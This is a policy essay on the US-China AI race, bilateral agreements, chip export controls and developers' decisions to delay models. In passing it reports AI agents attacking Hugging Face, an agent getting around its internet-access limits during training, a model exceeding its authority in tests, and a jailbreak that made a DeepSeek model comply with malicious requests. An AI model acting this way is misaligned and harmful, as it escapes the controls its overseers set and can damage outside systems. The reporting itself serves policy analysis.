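In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* mentions this agreement as a precedent for what Trump and Xi discussed two years later. The agreement restricts one use of AI and leaves both countries free to develop more capable systems.

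About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The statement set no limit on AI capability, so signing it would not have reduced the American lead. The American refusal probably had more to do with a dislike of international rules.

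After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that China and the United States would begin an official dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, they agreed to use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These promises are seventh on China's official list of the summit's outcomes, and nothing on the list limits capability (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other.

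Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. In the official Chinese account, Xi said only that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Bessent's account is therefore better evidence of what the American government wants to claim than of what China has accepted.

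Even by Bessent's account, the understanding limits how armies use AI, not how capable it becomes. A country could keep the promise and still build a system able to run a war by itself. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack.

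The promise would slow both armies if a person had to confirm every attack, and the one with the faster systems would lose more speed. It would slow them very little if a single approval could cover a whole operation. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. In September, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

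### Europe and countries further behind

The European Union is more favourable to limits. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, endorsed slower AI progress in her annual speech on 16 September 2026, and eight EU countries backed a call at the United Nations to control frontier models. The Brussels Times observes that Europe's AI Act already provides for tests, incident reports and capability thresholds, but neither the United States nor China wants to use such rules.

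A worldwide cap on frontier AI would restrict American and Chinese companies well before European ones. Europe would therefore give up little by supporting one, while Europeans would share the harm from a disaster abroad. Their support may well be sincere, but it is poor evidence of what Europe would accept if it had a serious chance of winning the race.

Britain's record is more mixed. It hosted the Bletchley summit and created the AI Security Institute, but it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement.

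India and Zambia are much further from the frontier and have asked mainly for access. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, said there that AI governance should also ensure access for everyone, especially in the global South. Zambia's meeting with China was about building capacity. These countries want useful technology and aren't racing the leading powers, so they are not laggards in the sense used here. The same is true of many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's members had to give up a weapon and accept inspections in return, which India and Zambia have not had to do.

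### What both sides have accepted

The table shows the main agreements and what each would do to the gap between the United States and China.

| Agreement | United States | China | Limit on capability | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | None | None |
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | None, only on use | None |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | None | None |
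| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | None | None, unless a warning reveals secrets |
| Human control of military AI, November 2026 | Announced | Not confirmed in writing | None, only on use | Little or none |
| Joint guardrails, November 2026 | Announced | Terms not published | Unknown | Unknown |

The agreements that both countries have clearly accepted do not change the gap between them. This fits the claim that a laggard refuses limits that keep it behind, but also the much simpler explanation that governments accept promises that require almost nothing of them. A proposal to slow both countries down would help show which explanation is right. If China refused a freeze but accepted an equal ceiling, concern about being second would be the better explanation. If it refused both, the drawbacks of slowing down or a hope of overtaking the United States would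 explain its behaviour just as well.

The Paris statement shows that a leader may refuse an agreement even if it leaves its lead intact. Such agreements may also take years to lead to a freeze. In the Soviet case, nine years passed between the partial test ban and the SALT freeze.

Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could make China's programme safer without slowing either country down. But detailed tests for a dangerous ability can reveal how to build it, and the United States, as the leader, probably has more to reveal. Its willingness to share those details would be better evidence of its interest in joint safety than another declaration.

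## Widening the lead: the argument, and what developers have done with leads

American officials have mostly treated their country's lead over China as a reason not to slow down. Some people who worry about AI risk think the United States should first widen its lead, because a large enough lead would give it room to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave some margin for making superintelligence safe, but one or two months would leave hardly any.

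The argument has three premises:

- A larger lead gives the leader time to spare.
- The leader spends that time on safety.
- The laggard gives up or bargains.

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, he said, each would have to worry that the other's systems were unsafe and that the other would use them to dominate it.

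He expected the United States to get ahead partly by speeding up and partly by holding China back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, but export controls on AI chips largely avoid that problem because they slow Chinese labs without hurrying American ones.

In January 2025, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* had defended the same controls mainly on grounds of power. He argued that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026–2027, at least for a while. Such AI could help build its own successors, so he thought the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. This fits badly with the safety argument, because a leader can't spend the same six months both on safety and on making its lead permanent, and a laggard that expects to fall behind for good has more reason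 to resist.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, contains both arguments. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, and its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, China is only a few months behind. Anthropic expects a race that close to push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. But in the favourable version the American lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody has given up any of it by waiting. The extra time is used to set "rules and norms", and Anthropic doesn't say how long a developer should hold a model back.

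### What chip controls have done to the lead

Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The United States has restricted both since 2022, so there is some evidence of what the controls have achieved.

In January 2025, Amodei judged that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China about six to seven months behind. The estimates used different methods, but comparing them provides no evidence that the lead has grown. Without the controls, it might have shrunk. A month of lead may also matter more now, if AI is improving faster.

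Anthropic blames distillation and the evasion of export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies reportedly train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work at all, which is barely within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. Besides distillation, following American work includes reading researchers' blog posts and picking up ideas that leak out of San Francisco house parties, which no export rule can stop. Tighter chip limits might add to the lead, but stopping distillation alone probably wouldn't produce the lead Anthropic hopes for.

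### Ahead of China, but not of the lab next door

A national lead doesn't necessarily give any company time to spare. Suppose an American lab is two months ahead of another American lab and 20 months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it pauses alone, its American rival overtakes it after about two months, even if export controls double its lead over China to 40 months.

The two American labs could use the longer lead if they stopped together. Amodei said in the 2025 interview that a law can bind every American company at once, whereas nothing similar exists between the United States and China. He also accepted the common objection that China would jump ahead if the United States regulated its labs, and he wanted a wider lead partly to remove that objection. On this view, the lead gives the government time to act, and companies benefit only if it does. Even a voluntary agreement among the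 companies might need the government's help, because of competition law.

President Trump's refusal to slow down counts against the argument. He already believed that the United States was far ahead, and a government's decisions should depend more on how big it thinks its lead is than on how big the lead actually is. Those who want a wider lead could reply that Congress would act differently with a two-year lead, but nobody can test that yet.

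The government can restrain a leading lab. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. The order restricted who could use the models but did not limit how fast Anthropic could build better ones.

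### How long the leader could wait

In Amodei's example, the United States uses a quarter of its lead for safety. If the lead is six or seven months, that is about seven weeks. With the lead Anthropic hopes for, it would be three to six months.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the United States gained that time only by waiting, it would use up its whole lead of 12 to 24 months. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

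The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes China would keep its present speed. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, argues that this is doubtful if Chinese progress depends on copying American models. In that case, American labs could slow down together without a treaty and still keep most of their lead. *America First* admits the argument is speculative and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones.

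A lab can also delay releasing a model without slowing its research. ChinaTalk considers a case in which Chinese labs gain about six months by following American work. If American labs kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. The public would see slower progress, but the labs would develop their most dangerous systems just as soon.

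Cutting computing power slows research directly, but by less than one might expect. In an illustration Amodei used in 2025, each tenfold increase in spending on training raises the share of coding tasks a model can solve by 20 percentage points. At that rate, halving spending would lower the share by only about six points.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. In Amodei's illustration, that advantage would be worth 19 points, and the United States would keep 13 after giving up half its computing power. Parrack thinks the advantage will matter more as AI improves, because computing power will increasingly do the work of researchers and other staff.

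Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If three American labs split their country's nine units equally, each would have only three times as much as a combined Chinese project. The advantage would shrink further if export controls failed during the slowdown.

### Models that developers held back

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. Developers have held back several models when they were ahead, and the earliest clear case is Claude. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

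Anthropic explained the delay that month in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It had not wanted to speed up AI progress, and it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic had held back to its own disadvantage while it seemed to be ahead, but having time to spare doesn't explain this very well. It waited because releasing a better model than anyone else's might make rivals hurry, and it saw less reason to wait once they had nearly caught up.

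GPT-4 fits the argument better. OpenAI finished its initial training in August 2022, spent about six months testing it and training it to behave better, and released it in March 2023. OpenAI's models stayed at the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard until March 2024, so its lead over public rivals turned out to be about a year.

But much of that work also made GPT-4 a better product, and Microsoft was already using the model in its Bing search engine five weeks before the release. OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the launch might affect racing between developers. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, they predicted that the launch would accelerate racing less if OpenAI waited another six months. OpenAI didn't wait, though it would probably have kept its lead if it had, which it couldn't have known at the time.

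The third model is Claude Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's account that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

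Anthropic mainly gave up sales. It could use the model in its own research during those four months, while its competitors couldn't train on the outputs. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting vulnerabilities.

Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei's reply listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. Of the nine, which Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, only the Mythos decision delayed a model. The others include strict filters against biological weapons and support for a California safety law. Two of them, backing export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, would also help preserve the American lead.

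Calvin's own list shows other uses of a strong position. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and it spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions had real downsides but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

### Pauses without a lead

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are hard to explain by a lead, because the company didn't have a secure one. After discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

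The testing company Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's best model on 7 September. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It gave no end date and said it would resume once confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

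A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic had released a model on 22 September that scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI seemed to be falling behind when it held back the successor.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In November, it postponed the start of its next model's training by more than six weeks, Mynavi News reported. Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures that month as first steps towards following the rules he wanted made law.

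| Decision | Developer's lead | Delay | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Probably ahead of public models | About a year | Worry about speeding up rivals |
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | About a year | Seven months from training to release | Testing and safety training |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Several months, by Amodei's estimate | Four months before general release | Its ability to attack software |
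| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | None that was secure | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's training and tool use, September 2026 | Level or behind | No end date given | An agent that evaded internet limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Level or behind | October release shelved | Tests in which it exceeded its authority |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Probably ahead | More than six weeks | Anthropic's own proposals for pacing |

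The three long delays with a known end all came from developers that were ahead, which gives the argument some support. But the delays were long for other reasons too. There was hardly any market for chatbots in early 2022, so developers probably thought they would lose little by waiting, and OpenAI needed part of the seven months to turn GPT-4 into a usable product.

Incidents and test results explain the timing of the 2026 decisions much better than leads do. OpenAI had no secure lead before or after the attack on Hugging Face, but it paused only after the attack, in September. This suggests that a developer doesn't need a lead to show restraint, though a lead may affect how long it is prepared to wait once a frightening incident has led it to pause.

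Seven decisions by two companies are too few to settle this. Companies also announce their delays but rarely mention worrying test results they decided to ignore, so the list may overstate how effective incidents are.

### Conditions in the safety policies

Anthropic has explicitly linked restraint to having a lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it should have before it develops or releases more dangerous models. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked those safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

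If labs will pause only when they have a significant lead, a close race can prevent any pause. Suppose two labs would each pause only with a lead of at least six months, and they are two months apart. Neither will pause, however dangerous their models become, although both might agree to pause together. Amodei thinks the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom be met. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

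According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented after the White House accord in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei, its chief executive, is less categorical and thinks a company that isn't leading can still have some influence on its rivals. Anthropic also went further than the policy requires when it postponed training in November without claiming to be far ahead.

OpenAI's condition depends on its rivals' safeguards, not on how far behind they are. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

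A careless laggard could therefore weaken the leader's safeguards once it was able to release such a system. Widening the lead would postpone that moment, which supports the case for a larger lead. But this argument depends on the laggard staying careless, and better safety practices among laggards would have the same benefit.

Anthropic presents evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support keeping such labs away from the most dangerous capabilities, but they don't show why the labs are less careful. If the labs skip precautions because they are behind, a wider lead could make them even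 less careful.

### Sabotage

The laggard may also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would stand by while a rival approached superintelligence. Other powers would have reason to interfere because the leader might dominate them if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of the AI.

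Rival states could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack data centres or power supplies openly, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat of sabotage already exists and should deter any state from seeking a monopoly. They still want the United States to make more of its own chips and to keep advanced ones away from terrorists and rogue states, so they don't object to every kind of advantage.

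Powell's condition for when bargaining fails helps show why sabotage might be tempting. In the earlier example, where war destroyed a tenth of the prize, a very patient state fought only if its rival's chance of winning was about to rise by more than 11 percentage points. If hidden sabotage destroys only 2% of the prize, a rise of just over two points is enough to make the state attack. The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the formula describes a conflict that settles the contest, while most sabotage would only delay the rival.

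Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of a large lead and expects an overwhelming American advantage in AI to deter aggression. Both views could be right at different times. A leader with far better cyber defences and weapons would be dangerous to attack, so the laggard would have most reason to act earlier, while the lead was growing and the leader was still vulnerable. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, which is in effect a question about that earlier period.

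Supporters of a wider lead can reply that sabotage requires the laggard to know when the leader is close to success and to be able to reach its data centres, and that good security makes both harder. Aschenbrenner wanted American labs to adopt much stricter security partly for this reason. Supporters can also argue that a close race isn't necessarily safe from sabotage, because each side may fear that the other is about to pull ahead.

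The evidence on both sides is mostly reasoning and analogy, apart from the role-playing games in which runners-up attacked the leader.

### A bargain from a position of strength

Aschenbrenner also expected a decisive lead to make a deal possible. The United States would offer its rivals a share of the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it against their governments, and in return they would stop racing. Anthropic likewise thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

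This offer faces the commitment problem, because the laggard could not make the leader keep its promise once the leader had superintelligence. The history of arms control gives the idea mixed support. The Soviet Union refused a freeze while it was far behind, and Japan accepted a lower limit in 1922 but later abandoned it.

### The spur to self-sufficiency

Export controls could also strengthen the laggard in the long run. Nvidia argues that Chinese companies will buy more chips from Huawei if they can't buy American ones, and Huawei could use the money to catch up. In the 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he didn't think it mattered because he expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030. A year later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he still thought China was several years behind in producing advanced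 chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period within the next several years.

Anthropic adds that China began its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they could still have sped it up. Anthropic also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Huawei's output could grow even as its share falls from 4% to 2%. If Nvidia's output tripled between those years, Huawei's would grow by half. But the figures are good evidence that Huawei won't catch up soon, so the disagreement is largely about timing. If the dangerous period ends by 2030, gaining time now is well worth a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2038. If it lasts for decades, the United States will have used up its influence over China's chip supply early, and may face a rival that needs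 less from it.

### Coordinating before the lead is larger

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that a wider lead could not provide enough time. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

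If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, and use other means to slow China down. This fallback is close to Amodei's plan, but Lifland would first use the existing lead to seek an agreement, whereas Amodei wants to protect the lead throughout.

Amodei objects to relying on an agreement because he thinks countries won't give up such a valuable technology without strong proof of danger. He told ChinaTalk that treaties might make things perhaps 10% safer, which would be worth having, and that people who wanted a pause should concentrate on finding compelling evidence. He said this 18 months before the attack on Hugging Face, which helped change his mind about the pace of AI, though he still opposes a complete halt.

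404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected in 2025 that people don't have to choose between an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one. Supporters of a wider lead can accept this and still doubt that China would keep an agreement. Their case is stronger if the United States begins to slow down as it tightens its controls, because China would then see some restraint in return for its disadvantage. Mowshowitz, who supports three bills to tighten the controls, thinks the American advantage is already large enough for reasonable precautions. If he is right, the United States can start taking them without waiting for a lead of 12 to 24 months.
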